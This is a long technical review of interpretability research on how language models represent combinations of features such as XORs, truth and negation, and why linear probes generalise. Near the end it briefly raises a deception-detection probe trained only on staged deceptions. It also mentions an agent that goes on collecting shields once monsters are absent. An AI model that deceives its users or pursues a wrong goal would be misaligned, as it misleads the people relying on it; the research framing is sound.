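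To answer, the model needs the difference between A and B, but not the difference between B and C or between C and A. Yet the interaction terms for all three pairs depended strongly on the corresponding differences. When Arora and colleagues subtracted either unneeded term from the activation, the model's accuracy barely changed. Without any intervention, the correct month was among its top three predictions for 85.4% of the prompts. Results on control prompts suggested that these pairwise structures can arise merely because the two months occur in the same text.

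This result is closer to Marks's puzzle than any from the artificial languages, because a modern trained model represented joint properties of its inputs that the task did not require, and removing them did no visible harm. But Arora and colleagues intervened only at the last token and one layer at a time, so the model could have recovered the information from elsewhere. Months are also closely related in ordinary text, unlike "Alice" and "not", so the differences between months may be useful in other prompts.

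### Adding up many weak signals

Marks gave most weight to a different explanation, in which the XOR is a sum of many features that the model computes because they are useful. Suppose a is "the first name is Michael" and b is "the last name is Jordan". Their conjunction identifies a famous basketball player, so it would be useful for a model to compute it and store it along its own direction. A probe can then read the XOR from a, b and this conjunction. This also works if the useful feature only coincides with the conjunction on the texts in the experiment.

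Many features might each correlate slightly with the conjunction "Alice is speaking and the sentence contains 'not'", beyond what their correlations with its two parts would produce, although no single useful feature corresponds to it. A probe could add these features up, and their errors would partly cancel.

Suppose each feature has a correlation r with the XOR once the separate effects of a and b are removed, and the features' errors are independent. Reading the XOR with 99% accuracy then takes about 540 features if r is 0.1, about 2,200 if r is 0.05, and about 13,500 if r is 0.02. LLaMA-2-13B can't have 13,500 such features, because its activations have only 5,120 entries and so at most that many independent signals. Incidental computation therefore explains the XORs only if there are hundreds of features with a correlation of 0.1, or a few with much stronger correlations. Marks found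 it surprising that so many features would correlate with a combination of two arbitrary properties and only weakly with the properties themselves, but he favoured this explanation because the others seemed worse to him.

The shuffled model is not evidence against the aggregation account, because a model that computes nothing useful has no useful features to add up. The single-neuron calculation also weakens Marks's objection, because it implies that many neurons carry a faint signal about the XOR of two features, whatever the neurons are for. On this reading, the aggregation and interference accounts describe much the same mechanism, the first in terms of useful features and the second in terms of imperfect neurons.

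### Why XORs of many features should be weaker

Rohin Shah, whose conjecture started the debate, divided the proposals into incidental and utility explanations and expected both to be partly true. Some XORs, such as whether an answer is correct, are useful enough for a model to treat them like basic features. Incidental explanations are needed only for the rest.

He thought most incidental mechanisms would imply what he called a decay postulate: the effect weakens as an XOR combines more basic features. Marks had worried that a model that computes XORs indiscriminately would go on to compute XORs of XORs, unless it somehow kept track of which features were basic. Under the decay postulate, the model doesn't need to keep track. In the calculation above with w = 0.1, a feature shifts a neuron's output by 0.05 and a pairwise XOR shifts it by 0.004. If the next layer receives that XOR at a strength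 of 0.004 and combines it with a third feature of strength 0.1, the result is 0.4 × 0.004 × 0.1 = 0.00016. Each additional feature makes the signal about 25 times smaller.

The theory of very wide random networks supports the postulate in a simplified setting. In *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, Yang and Salman (2019) studied a fully connected network whose inputs are independent ±1 bits. The network's kernel, which measures how similarly the network treats two inputs, breaks down exactly into XORs of subsets of the bits. The strength of each XOR depends only on how many bits it combines. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) cites their proof that the strengths follow an ordering, separately for even and odd numbers of bits, and concludes that methods based on such kernels have great difficulty learning the XOR of all the bits.

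The outputs of a single ReLU layer without biases can contain XORs of two or four bits, but not of three. Each neuron outputs half its weighted sum plus half the absolute value of that sum. The sum contains only single bits. The absolute value stays the same when every bit changes sign, and so does an XOR of two or four bits, but an XOR of three bits changes sign and therefore cannot be part of the absolute value. Three-way XORs can appear only with biases or further layers. With 100 input bits, a single bit accounts for about 160 times as much of the variance in the neurons' outputs as a pairwise XOR does, and a pairwise XOR for about 10,000 times as much as a four-way one.

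The months experiment partly tests the postulate in a trained model. When prompts contained three months but no longer posed the task, Arora and colleagues still found the pairwise structures, but not the three-way structure that corresponds to the answer. That structure appeared only when the prompt required it, and not until around layer 18 of 32. This fits the postulate, which predicts that models compute pairwise combinations even when the task doesn't need them, but compute three-way combinations only when needed. The test is partial because they looked for one particular three-way structure and could have missed a three-way interaction with no clear geometric shape.

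### Computing combinations in case they are needed

The essayist gwern suggested why training might favour computing combinations that mostly go unused. He compared a language model to reservoir computing, in which a fixed, usually random network transforms its input in many ways and a trained readout selects the useful results. A transformer's early layers have no earlier state that summarises the task, so they cannot determine which facts about the text will matter. Computing many combinations at the start could therefore help, because later layers can select the few that suit the prompt and discard the rest.

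This account lies between Shah's two classes, since training would have rewarded combining features in general but not any particular XOR. Marks considered a version in which layers 0 to 5 compute all XORs and later layers compute only the ones they need. He pointed out that this would explain has_alice XOR has_not, which combines two properties of single words, but not necessarily has_alice XOR label, because a model probably doesn't compute whether a statement is true until later layers. Another commenter doubted the premise, since attention gives even the first layer access to all earlier tokens.

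If Gwern's suggestion is right, XORs without a use should fade in models that predict nearly perfectly. They should also be rarer in models whose training favours sparse activations and in small models trained to imitate a larger one, because both procedures remove what a model doesn't need. Deleting the XORs from a model should leave its performance on familiar tasks intact but make it worse at learning new ones, including from examples in the prompt. No tests of these predictions seem to have been published.

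The order of events across layers loosely fits the suggestion. Intrinsic dimension rises and then falls in trained models, as it would if they first computed many combinations of features and then dropped most of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the interaction terms for the two unneeded pairs of months began to lose their structure at layers 17 and 18, just as the answer emerged. But later layers could also cause these declines by overwriting the activation with the answer, and neither experiment distinguishes the two explanations.

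## Which combinations do models compute because they use them?

When a combination helps to predict text, Shah's explanation that models compute it because it is useful is simpler than any incidental one. The best-studied case is negation, where the truth of a statement is the XOR of whether it contains "not" and whether it would be true without the "not".

### Truth as a combination

The table covers four statements about one city. m is +1 if the city is in the country the statement names and −1 if it isn't, and p is +1 if the statement is plain and −1 if it contains "not".

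| Statement | m | p | Truth (m·p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo is in Norway | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Oslo is in Peru | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Oslo is not in Norway | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Oslo is not in Peru | −1 | −1 | +1 |

A statement that a city is or is not in a country is true when either the city is in that country (the match, m) or the statement contains "not" (the polarity, p), but not both.

Whether the city and country match is already a combination of two features. If the only cities are Paris and Rome and the only countries are France and Italy, they match when the city is Paris and the country is France, or when neither is true. This is the negation of an XOR. So if a linear probe can tell which of these statements are true, the model has combined its input non-linearly, even for statements without "not".

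Representing whether statements are true can help a model predict text. In some texts, true statements occur alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so distinguishing the two kinds of text improves predictions of the next statement. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data of this sort. It learned to separate true from false statements linearly, which lowered its loss.

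In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared plain and negated statements in the LLaMA 2 models, using the city statements that Marks later used in his Alice and Bob example. At the final full stop, true and false statements separated clearly along the top principal components. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for plain statements was opposite to the one for negated statements. The two directions were roughly perpendicular around layer 12 and lined up in later layers.

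The formula with an interaction term accounts for this rotation. Write the activation as

x = c + p·v_p + m·v_m + mp·v_t

where v_t, the vector for truth, is the interaction term between match and polarity. Going from a false plain statement to a true one changes m from −1 to +1, which moves the activation by 2(v_m + v_t). Going from a false negated statement to a true one changes m from +1 to −1, which moves it by 2(v_t − v_m). If v_m and v_t are perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between these two movements is

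(|v_t|² − |v_m|²) / (|v_t|² + |v_m|²)

This is −1 if there is no interaction term, 0 if the two vectors are equally long, and close to 1 if v_t is much longer. The rotation therefore means the interaction term starts out small and grows larger than the match. Marks and Tegmark give the same explanation in words, with "close association" as the feature that reverses under negation.

Accidental interactions may also grow with depth, but those Houghton and colleagues found in networks trained on purely additive data were tiny. An interaction term that becomes larger than the term for one of the features it combines is hard to explain as a by-product.

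### A direction that reverses and one that does not

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, fitted a formula of this kind directly. They approximate the activation of a statement as

x = μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and μ is the average activation of statements on the same topic with the same polarity. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true whatever the polarity. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones.

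Their main model was the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B, and they took activations from layer 12 at the last token. The statements covered six topics, such as city locations and the symbols of chemical elements, with between 164 and 1,496 statements per topic and a negated copy of each. They fitted both directions on five topics and tested them on the sixth. They scored each direction by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen false one. For t_G it was close to 1 on both plain and negated statements. For t_P it was close to 1 on plain statements but close to 0 on negated ones, meaning that false negated statements almost always lay further along t_P than true ones. They found a similar pair of directions in versions of Gemma, Gemma 2, LLaMA 2 and Mistral.

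The reversing direction t_P has the coefficient τp, the product of truth and polarity. Since τ = m·p and p² = 1, τp equals m, so t_P is the same vector as v_m, the vector for the match, and t_G is the same as v_t. This means t_P is the interaction term if truth and polarity are the basic features, while t_G is the interaction term if match and polarity are. Any single layer's activations fit both descriptions equally well. The match dominates in early layers and truth takes over later, which favours the match as the basic feature.

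The cosine also roughly measures salience. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports a cosine of −0.415 between the truth axes for plain and negated statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. By the formula above, the match accounts for about 2.4 times as much variation as truth. Accordingly, an axis fitted to plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones.

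In LLaMA3-8B, by contrast, truth was more salient than the match. Bürger and colleagues removed differences of topic and sentence type from the activations, averaged the true and false statements separately in each set, and ran PCA. The first component was nearly parallel to t_G (cosine 0.98) and the second to t_P (0.97). Together, the two components accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the raw activations.

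### Does the model act on the truth direction?

None of this shows that a model uses the direction for truth. Bürger and colleagues left interventions to future work, but Marks and Tegmark had already run some. They gave the LLaMA 2 models two labelled examples and then a statement such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", followed by "This statement is:". They added a vector to the activation at the end of the statement and measured how far the model's preference between "TRUE" and "FALSE" moved. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treated a false statement exactly as it treats true ones, or the reverse.

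One of their vectors was the average activation of true city statements minus that of false ones, using equal numbers of plain and negated statements. The match cancels out in this difference, leaving a vector along v_t. When tested in LLaMA-2-13B on statements about a different topic, the vector scored 0.85 for making the model treat false statements as true and 0.97 for the reverse.

That is good evidence that the model's answers depend on this direction, but two other results make it harder to interpret. All the Spanish statements were plain, so truth and match coincided, and a vector from plain city statements alone did nearly as well (0.77 and 0.90). A vector from nonfactual text, which captured only whether the last token was likely or unlikely, still scored 0.70 and 0.54. A direction can therefore push the answer towards "TRUE" without representing truth.

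Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, designed an intervention to distinguish an XOR from the features it combines. Their prompts contain an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The model must decide whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. When both sentences are about the same event, the claim is true if their polarities agree and false if they differ, so the answer is the product of the two polarities.

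Doan and colleagues searched Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini for a 64-dimensional part of the activation that carries the product of the two polarities. They then ran each model on one prompt while replacing that part with the corresponding part from another prompt. If the part carries the product, the replacement should reverse the answer when the prompts differ in one polarity and leave it unchanged when they differ in both. At the last token of the claim, the answer came out as predicted in at least 99.8% of cases in every condition for both models. Doan and colleagues also filled the part with values from randomly chosen prompts. This lowered accuracy by 50 to 64 percentage points more than doing the same to a random part of equal size, so the models need the part that carries the product.

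This method succeeds in changing the answer partly because it searches for whatever part of the activation does so. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the control conditions and the test of necessity. Doan and colleagues also concede that, when the events match, the product cannot be distinguished from the model's decision between true and false, which we would already expect to affect the answer. The experiment still establishes that the model computes this XOR and that its answer depends on it.

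Another experiment by Doan and colleagues bears on the RAX claim. It used prompts in which the assumption and the claim are about different events, so the answer is "cannot be determined" whatever the polarities are, and the model has no use for their product. They copied the same part of the activation from these prompts into prompts with matching events. If the models stored the XOR of any two features in a fixed way, copies with the same product as the original should have left the answer unchanged, but they did so in only 0.1% to 13.5% of cases. The experiment doesn't show whether the models fail to form the product when they have no use for it, or form it but store it differently.

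### When the answers ignore the combination

A model can also fail to use a combination that its task requires. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six families of open models whether negated statements about cities were true, and trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt. The measure was d′, which is how far true statements score above false ones, in standard deviations. It is 0 at chance, negative if false statements score higher, and at most 4.54 on this dataset.

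Before any fine-tuning, probes scored 4.54 in every model. The answers of two open models scored much lower, at 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. The negative score means that Apertus favoured "true" more for the false statements. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, raised the scores to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54 for Apertus. Qwen3 and OLMo 3 judged the statements perfectly even without fine-tuning.

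Laubrock concludes that the combination of fact and negation was available to every model all along. The probes' perfect accuracy doesn't establish this. Every statement in the set contains "not", so the true statements are the ones where city and country don't match, and a probe can succeed by reading whether they match and reversing the sign.

Probes trained on plain statements and tested on negated ones are more informative. The probe responds to v_t + v_m in training and to v_t − v_m in the test, so a negative score means it picks up the match (v_m) more strongly than truth (v_t). Before fine-tuning, the scores were −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. Afterward, they were +0.69 and +3.05. The truth direction thus became stronger relative to the match direction at the same stage of training as the answers became correct.

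Laubrock also copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the untuned ones, at one layer and a few tokens at a time. In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's activations at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, even though the later layers were untuned. Those layers could evidently use the combination when it was present. In Apertus, the same copy transferred at most 23%, and most of the improvement came from activations at the tokens after the statement.

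This change would have been useful during training, because the fine-tuning data of both models contained thousands of requests to judge whether a statement is true (2,685 for OLMo 2). The utility explanation predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from a search of the data, not from an experiment that removes those requests.

### Conjunctions with an obvious use

Conjunctions are useful wherever two words together mean something that neither means alone. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence by looking in the Pythia models for neurons that respond to compound words such as "social security". In the early layers, each neuron it found responded to many unrelated phrases, but a handful of neurons together identified a particular one. The conjunctions were therefore represented in superposition. The study shows what the neurons respond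 to, but not what later layers do with their outputs.

Names are a clearer case because the model uses the combination of first and last name to recall a fact. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The first layers bring the first name to the position of the last name, and the neurons of the next few layers then make the sport readable by a linear probe. Adding separate contributions from each name could not do this in general. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but if each name added a fixed amount to the basketball score, "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" would have the same combined score as the two real players. Nanda and colleagues could not work out how the individual neurons perform the lookup.

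In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced such steps in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how the features active on one prompt influence one another and the output. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas and features for capitals both fed into features for the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

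This shows that the model uses both "Texas" and "capital", but it is weak evidence that the model computes their conjunction. If "Texas" raises the score of every Texan place and "capital" raises the score of every capital, Austin gets the highest score by addition alone. Arithmetic is a better example from the same work. Some features responded when the model was adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which fixes the last digit of the sum as 5. Neither number's last digit alone gives any information about the last digit of the sum, so separate contributions from the two numbers cannot produce it.

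The word "not" poses the same problem. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, point out that "Colosseum" and "country" can each contribute separately to the answer "Italy", whereas "not" can precede any word and favours no answer by itself. They considered two ways a model might complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". It could promote animals in general and suppress amphibians, or build a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes mammals. The second needs a true interaction between "not" and the word that follows.

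Zhou and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 648 pairs of prompts, each pair having one prompt with a negation and one without. By layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, a linear classifier could detect the negation almost perfectly at the position of the negated word, where the activation looked like the sum of "not" and the word. Around layer 14, attention carried the result to the end of the prompt. Blocking attention to earlier tokens in these layers sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, so the models depend on this step.

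To see what the step contributes, they converted its output into scores for words. For "not gas" it promoted "solid", and for "not in Asia" it promoted "America". Another language model judged that at least one promoted word fitted the negated phrase in more than 80% of prompts, and that at least one suppressed word belonged to the negated concept in more than 30%. The 80% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a prompt counted if even one of the top ten words fitted in any of about nine layers. Comparing it with the 30% is fairer, and that comparison favours the interaction.

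Suppression can involve an interaction too. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) traces it to attention heads that support the original answer when the prompt isn't negated and attend less to the answer tokens when it is. Hoagy proposed much the same mechanism for accidental XORs, but here it serves a purpose.

Even with this machinery, Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer on only 50.5% of negated prompts, against 95.2% of plain ones. For example, it would complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Yet in 97.4% of pairs, adding the negation shifted its preference in the right direction. Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to attention in later layers, which they say promotes words that are merely related to the topic. Disabling that attention from the best starting layer onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts to 67.8%. A model can thus compute a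 useful combination and pass it on, but still answer wrongly because other components outweigh it.

### Applying the tests to has_alice XOR has_not

Three kinds of evidence, of unequal strength, can distinguish a combination that a model uses from one that a probe can merely read. Intervening on the combination is the most direct. For truth and negation, researchers have found that changing the combination changes the model's answer to match, and that scrambling it makes accuracy drop sharply. Nobody has published either test for has_alice XOR has_not.

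The first test, replacing an XOR with its opposite, would be hard to set up. It is informative only if one can predict what the model should then write, and nobody knows what a model should write differently when Alice's sentence with "not" looks like Bob's. The scrambling test needs no such prediction. One could replace the activation's coordinate along the XOR direction with that of a randomly chosen statement, measure how much the next-token probabilities change, and compare this with the effect of equally large changes along random directions. If the XOR direction mattered no more than the random ones, the combination would be readable but unused, at least at that layer and on those texts. The nearest existing test is one that Arora and colleagues ran on pairs of months.

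Marks found the XOR less salient than either of the features it combines. In LLaMA3-8B, truth was the largest source of variation left after Bürger and colleagues removed differences of topic and sentence type. This contrast fits the idea that models make useful combinations prominent, but the comparison is loose because the preprocessing differs. Salience alone also cannot settle whether models compute a combination because they use it. Truth was less salient than the match in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in LLaMA-2-13B the answer would depend on the layer, whereas Marks looked only at layer 14.

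The point in training when a combination appears could be better evidence of whether the model uses it. A combination that training rewards should emerge when it starts to reduce the loss, which may be long after the features it combines appear. An accidental one should appear as soon as both features are readable and grow with them. The toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues followed the first pattern, memorising individual facts within a few steps and separating true from false only much later. Zhou and colleagues found that OLMo 2's accuracy on negated prompts fell early in training and then recovered, but accuracy measures the model's answers, not its representations.

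The only test of has_alice XOR has_not is the inconclusive attempt on Pythia-70m. A proper test would track probes for the speaker, "not" and their XOR across the published checkpoints of a model large enough to show the effect. OLMo 2 would be a candidate if Marks's result holds in that model.

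## Why do linear probes generalise if XOR directions exist?

A probe is useful mainly on text its builder has not labelled. Someone who trains a truth probe on statements about cities wants it to work on statements about chemistry too. Probes often generalise this way, and their accuracy tends to fall gradually as the new text becomes less like the training text. Marks's first objection to the RAX claim was that probes should not generalise at all if XORs are as prominent as the features they combine.

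### A background feature that never varies

Let a be the feature the probe should read, such as positive sentiment, and let b be a background feature, such as whether the text is about a film. If b is false in every training example, a and a XOR b are true in exactly the same examples, so the training data cannot show which one the probe should read. If b is then true in every test example, a XOR b is the opposite of a.

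A probe trained to detect a uses both the a direction and the XOR direction, because both predict the label in training. If a, b and their XOR lie along perpendicular directions and the activations vary equally along all three, logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, gives a and the XOR equal weight. When b changes in the test, the two contributions cancel, and the accuracy is 50%. Marks first presents a flawed version of this argument that gives the same figure. It assumes that the probe reads only one of the two directions, and averages the 100% it would score by reading a with the 0% it would score by reading the XOR.

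The argument doesn't require b to be correlated with a, since b doesn't vary in training. Any two collections of text differ in some feature that the model represents, so Marks's reasoning implies that no probe should generalise even to slightly different text.

### How strong does the XOR have to be?

The conclusion depends on the XOR being as strong as a. A small model shows what happens when it is weaker. In the ±1 coding, where ab is the XOR with its sign reversed, write the activation as

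x = s_a·a·e₁ + s_b·b·e₂ + s_x·ab·e₃ + noise

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the three s are strengths, and the noise has the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The numbers that follow are calculations from this formula, not measurements on a language model.

In training b is −1, so ab equals −a. Changing a from false to true moves the activation by 2(s_a·e₁ − s_x·e₃). With equal noise in all directions, the best linear probe points the same way, so its weights are w = s_a·e₁ − s_x·e₃. Its score on the training data is a(s_a² + s_x²) plus noise, which means that the XOR makes the probe look better there than it would without it. In the test b is +1 and ab equals a, so the score becomes

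w·x = a·(s_a² − s_x²) + noise

The noise in the score has a standard deviation of σ·√(s_a² + s_x²). The signal divided by this number determines the test accuracy. The table uses s_a = 1 and σ = 0.3, which give a training accuracy above 99.9% in every row.

| Strength of the XOR (s_x) | Accuracy after b changes |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 98.7% |
| 0.7 | 92% |
| 0.9 | 68% |
| 1.0 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 17% |

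The probe's signal depends on the squares of the two strengths, so an XOR half as strong as a cancels only a quarter of it, but an XOR stronger than a reverses the probe's answers. Shah had argued in the online debate, without doing this calculation, that if a is, say, twice as strong as the XOR, it should still outweigh the XOR when b changes, and the probe should give the same answers with a little less confidence.

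The directions v_a and v_ab need not be perpendicular. Changing a moves the activation by 2(v_a − v_ab) in training and by 2(v_a + v_ab) in the test. The dot product of these two movements is 4(|v_a|² − |v_ab|²), whatever the angle between the vectors.

### Many background features at once

A new kind of text usually differs from the training text in more than one way. Suppose that n background features are constant in training and that each has its own XOR with a, of strength s_x. If all n change, the score is a(s_a² − n·s_x²). At s_x = 0.3, one change cancels 9% of the signal from a, and about eleven changes bring the probe down to chance. Low salience therefore weakens Marks's argument but doesn't refute it, because many weak XORs together can harm the probe as much as one strong XOR.

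However, the background features that stay the same help the probe. If only k of the n features change, the score is a(s_a² + (n − 2k)·s_x²). With eleven constant features at s_x = 0.3, accuracy is still 99.5% after five have changed, then falls to 90% after eight, 67% after ten and 51% after all eleven. With a hundred constant features, 56 would have to change before the probe did worse than chance. This roughly matches the pattern Marks describes for real probes, whose accuracy falls further the more the text changes.

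The probe also uses XORs of a with two or more background features, because in training they too equal a or its opposite. If b₁ and b₂ both change, the product a·b₁·b₂ keeps its sign, so its direction still supports the probe. If an XOR's strength shrinks by a factor r with every feature it adds, as Shah's decay postulate suggests, the score when all n features change is a·s_a²·(1 − r²)ⁿ, which never reaches zero for r below 1. For r = 0.3 and eleven changed features, the accuracy is 77%, not 51%. At r = 1, where all XORs are as strong as basic features, a single change brings the probe to chance, which is Marks's original result.

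### What a penalty on the weights does

How much a probe relies on a direction depends on noise as well as salience. When the noise differs between directions, the probe that fits the training data best weights each direction by its strength divided by the variance of its noise. Suppose a has strength 1 and noise with standard deviation 0.3, while the XOR has strength 0.1 and noise with standard deviation 0.02. The activations vary far less along the XOR's direction, but the XOR is stronger relative to its noise, so the probe relies mostly on it. After b changes, the probe is right in about 1% of cases.

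The usual penalty on squared weights protects against this, because a probe needs a large weight to exploit a direction of strength 0.1. Under a heavy penalty, the weights become proportional to the strengths, here 1 and −0.1, and the probe's accuracy after b changes is above 99.9%. Newgas relied on this effect in his reply to Marks.

He goes a little too far in concluding that the probe will use only one of the two directions. With equal noise, the probe that reaches a given training score with the smallest weights uses both. If s_x is 0.5, a probe that uses only a needs weights of norm 1 to reach a score of 1, a probe that uses only the XOR needs norm 2, and one that uses both needs 0.89. The penalty gives each direction weight in proportion to its strength, so the XOR's weight is smaller but not zero.

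Marks also asked why a model would make basic features stronger than XORs. If XORs are by-products, they are weak for the reasons behind the decay postulate. If the model computes them because they are useful, Shah expects it to devote less of its weights to them, since they lower the loss less than basic features do.

A small simulation supports the idea that a feature becomes salient when a network uses it. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two numbers through a fixed random transformation and then a small ReLU network. They compared an untrained network with networks trained to make the two numbers linearly recoverable. With 1,024 neurons, a linear readout recovered both numbers almost perfectly in every case. But the two numbers accounted for only about 20% of the variation in the untrained network's outputs, compared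 with 78% after training and 99% after training with weight decay.

Their explanation is that a readout needs large weights to use a direction with little variation, so weight decay pushes whatever the readout needs into the directions with the most variation. By the same reasoning, weight decay should make a language model represent the features its later layers use more prominently, but it doesn't push combinations that no layer uses to become prominent. Extending the explanation to language models is a conjecture, because the simulation used continuous numbers and a single readout, and contained no XORs.

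### A new speaker and a new "not"

Marks tested his argument by training a truth probe on statements that began with "Alice:" and applying it to statements that began with "Bob:". The two speakers had different statements, so some of the cities were also new to the probe. The probe generalised well, even though the XOR of speaker and truth was readable in the same activations. By the calculation above, this should happen if that XOR is much weaker than truth.

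A probe trained on statements without "not" did much worse on statements with it. Here the XOR is whether the city and country match, which is a strong feature.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the transfer test from plain to negated statements at every layer of four models, focusing on the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on plain statements separated true from false almost perfectly on other plain statements. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning it almost always ranked false statements above true ones, but it transferred well in the middle layers.

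They also measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along the match direction and how much along the truth direction. These shares are proportional to the squares of the strengths, so by the calculation above, the difference between them predicts whether a probe transfers. At layer 7, the match accounted for about 38% and truth for about 10%, which correctly predicts that the probe's answers are reversed. At layer 12, both accounted for about 33%, and by the middle layers truth had the larger share. The probe recovers just where the two shares cross, which is the best quantitative support for the formula in a language model, though it comes from a single pair of features.

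If "not" only added a fixed vector to the activation, it would shift the scores of all negated statements by the same amount. A probe with its old threshold might then label them all false, but it would still rank the true ones above the false ones, so its AUROC would remain near 1. Only an interaction between truth and "not" can reverse the ranking.

A more flexible classifier has the same problem, because the training data doesn't contain the information it needs. Poulis and colleagues cite Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), who found that non-linear truth classifiers built by Azaria and Mitchell also failed on negated statements.

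### Is this only a spurious correlation?

Marks and Shah disagreed about whether XORs cause a new kind of failure. People who build probes already worry about correlations between the target and other features. When Marks assembled his statements about cities, he had to make sure that a probe couldn't use the word "China" as a sign of truth, because China has a disproportionate number of large cities. Marks argued that XORs cause trouble even when the target is uncorrelated with every basic feature.

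Shah replied that constant features could cause failures even without XORs. He cited an example from his earlier work on agents that pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. An agent trained in a simple grid world where monsters are almost always present learns to collect shields, and keeps collecting them when there are no monsters. Marks objected that this agent fails because shields and high scores were correlated in training. Without that correlation, it would not learn to value shields, even if monsters were always present. Removing the correlation would not remove an XOR of "monsters are present" and "the score is high".

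Marks granted that his problem could be called a spurious correlation between a and a XOR b. Shah answered that he would put it exactly that way and saw no reason for a sharp distinction. The remaining dispute was practical. Marks thought that a developer could deal with a modest list of unwanted features, even odd ones such as "true according to Alice", but not with every Boolean function of them. The developer would have to hope that the XORs were too weakly represented to matter, and the banana result showed that they sometimes do matter, at least with CCS. Shah also expected the odd XORs to be weakly represented, and he preferred probes trained on labels anyway.

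A simple calculation favours Shah's description and makes Marks's worry smaller. If a is independent of b, the correlation between a and their XOR, ab, is the average of b. This is −1 or +1 when b is constant and 0 when b is true half the time, so balancing b in the dataset also removes the correlation between a and ab. More generally, if N background features are balanced and independent of one another and of a, then a is uncorrelated with its XOR with any combination of them. The work of building the dataset therefore grows with the number of background features, not the number of their combinations.

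Even a rough balance is enough. The next table shows how accurately a least-squares probe with plenty of training data classifies texts where b is true. It uses the earlier model with s_a = 1 and σ = 0.3, with the XOR as strong as a.

| Share of training examples in which b is true | Accuracy where b is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 81% |
| 5% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 99.7% |

In the few examples where b is true, a and the XOR have opposite values, so a probe that relied on the XOR would get them badly wrong. This may explain much of why ordinary probes generalise, since real text datasets are rarely completely uniform in any respect. With only a thousand training examples, however, 1% is ten examples, and a probe with 5,120 weights could memorise them.

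Marks's worry still applies to features that nobody can vary in the training data. For example, someone who wants a probe to detect when a model is deceiving its users may have only staged deceptions to train it on. "This situation is staged" would then be true in every training example and false in every real deception the probe is meant to detect.

### Probes that meet new combinations

A direct test would train a probe on some combinations of known features and test it on others. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did this with artificial activations in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. Each activation was a weighted sum of a few concept vectors, chosen from a list with more concepts than the activations had dimensions. The probe had to tell whether the strength of concept 1 was above 0.5. In training, concept 1 appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list, while examples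 without it could contain any of the others. In the test, concept 1 appeared only with concepts from the second half.

With up to 500 concepts, the linear probe was right in 83% of the test cases and sparse coding in 92%. Sparse coding learns a set of concept vectors and then, for each activation, searches for a few of them that add up to it. The same search reached about 97% when it had the true concept vectors, so the activations contained the information needed. With thousands of concepts, sparse coding no longer learned good vectors and did worse than the probe.

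XORs cannot explain the probe's errors, because the activations were sums with no interaction term. The errors came from a spurious correlation in the training data. Concepts from the second half never appeared alongside concept 1 in training, so their presence was evidence that the answer was "no". In the test, they were always present. If every concept had its own dimension, the probe could have read concept 1 exactly and would not have needed this evidence. In superposition, interference makes its reading of concept 1 inexact, so using the correlation improves its training score.

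Barin-Pacela and colleagues could not run the same test on language models, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. Instead, they compared the methods on eight text-classification datasets, using activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Linear probes averaged 95.6% and sparse coding 95.8%, but the test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts.

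Images are easier to work with, because a program can draw every combination of shape, size, colour and position. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) trained linear probes on 10% of all combinations and tested them on unseen ones. The closer a vision model's activations were to a sum of one vector per concept, the better the probes did. The correlation held for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9%. This would be expected if interaction terms cause the errors, though better models might score higher on both measures for some other reason.

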